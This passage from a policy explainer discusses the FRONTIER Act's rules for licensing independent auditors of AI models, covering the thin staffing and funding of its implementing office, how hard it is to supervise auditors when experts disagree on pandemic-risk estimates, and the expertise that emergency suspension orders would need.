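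The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for the IVO licensing rules also covers minimum requirements for frameworks and criteria for when a modified model counts as substantially changed. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office responsible for this work. The bill specifies no staff and authorises no budget, and the only fee it lets the Under Secretary charge pays for the register of developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the verification market would take years to set up, while the restriction on state laws would apply at once.

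An office without specialists can still check that an audit report has every required part, ask what the auditor was not allowed to see, recalculate simple figures and order a second assessment. But in New York City, the department that enforces the hiring law missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in the same reports.

Supervising auditors is hardest when experts disagree. In the earlier example, a model passes the bill's test if the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 and fails if it is 1 in 400. If one IVO estimates 1 in 1,000 and another estimates 1 in 400, an official who can't assess their methods has to choose by reputation or pay for a third opinion. The bill's expert panels would advise only on licences, not on disagreements like this.

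Emergency orders would need even more expertise. At a hearing on an order suspending a model, the developer will bring the people who built the model, and the Secretary of Commerce will have to justify the order to them. The government could call the IVO's staff as witnesses, but the IVO may want to keep its contract with the developer. The Secretary needs at least a few government specialists who have read the files and can rerun the decisive test.
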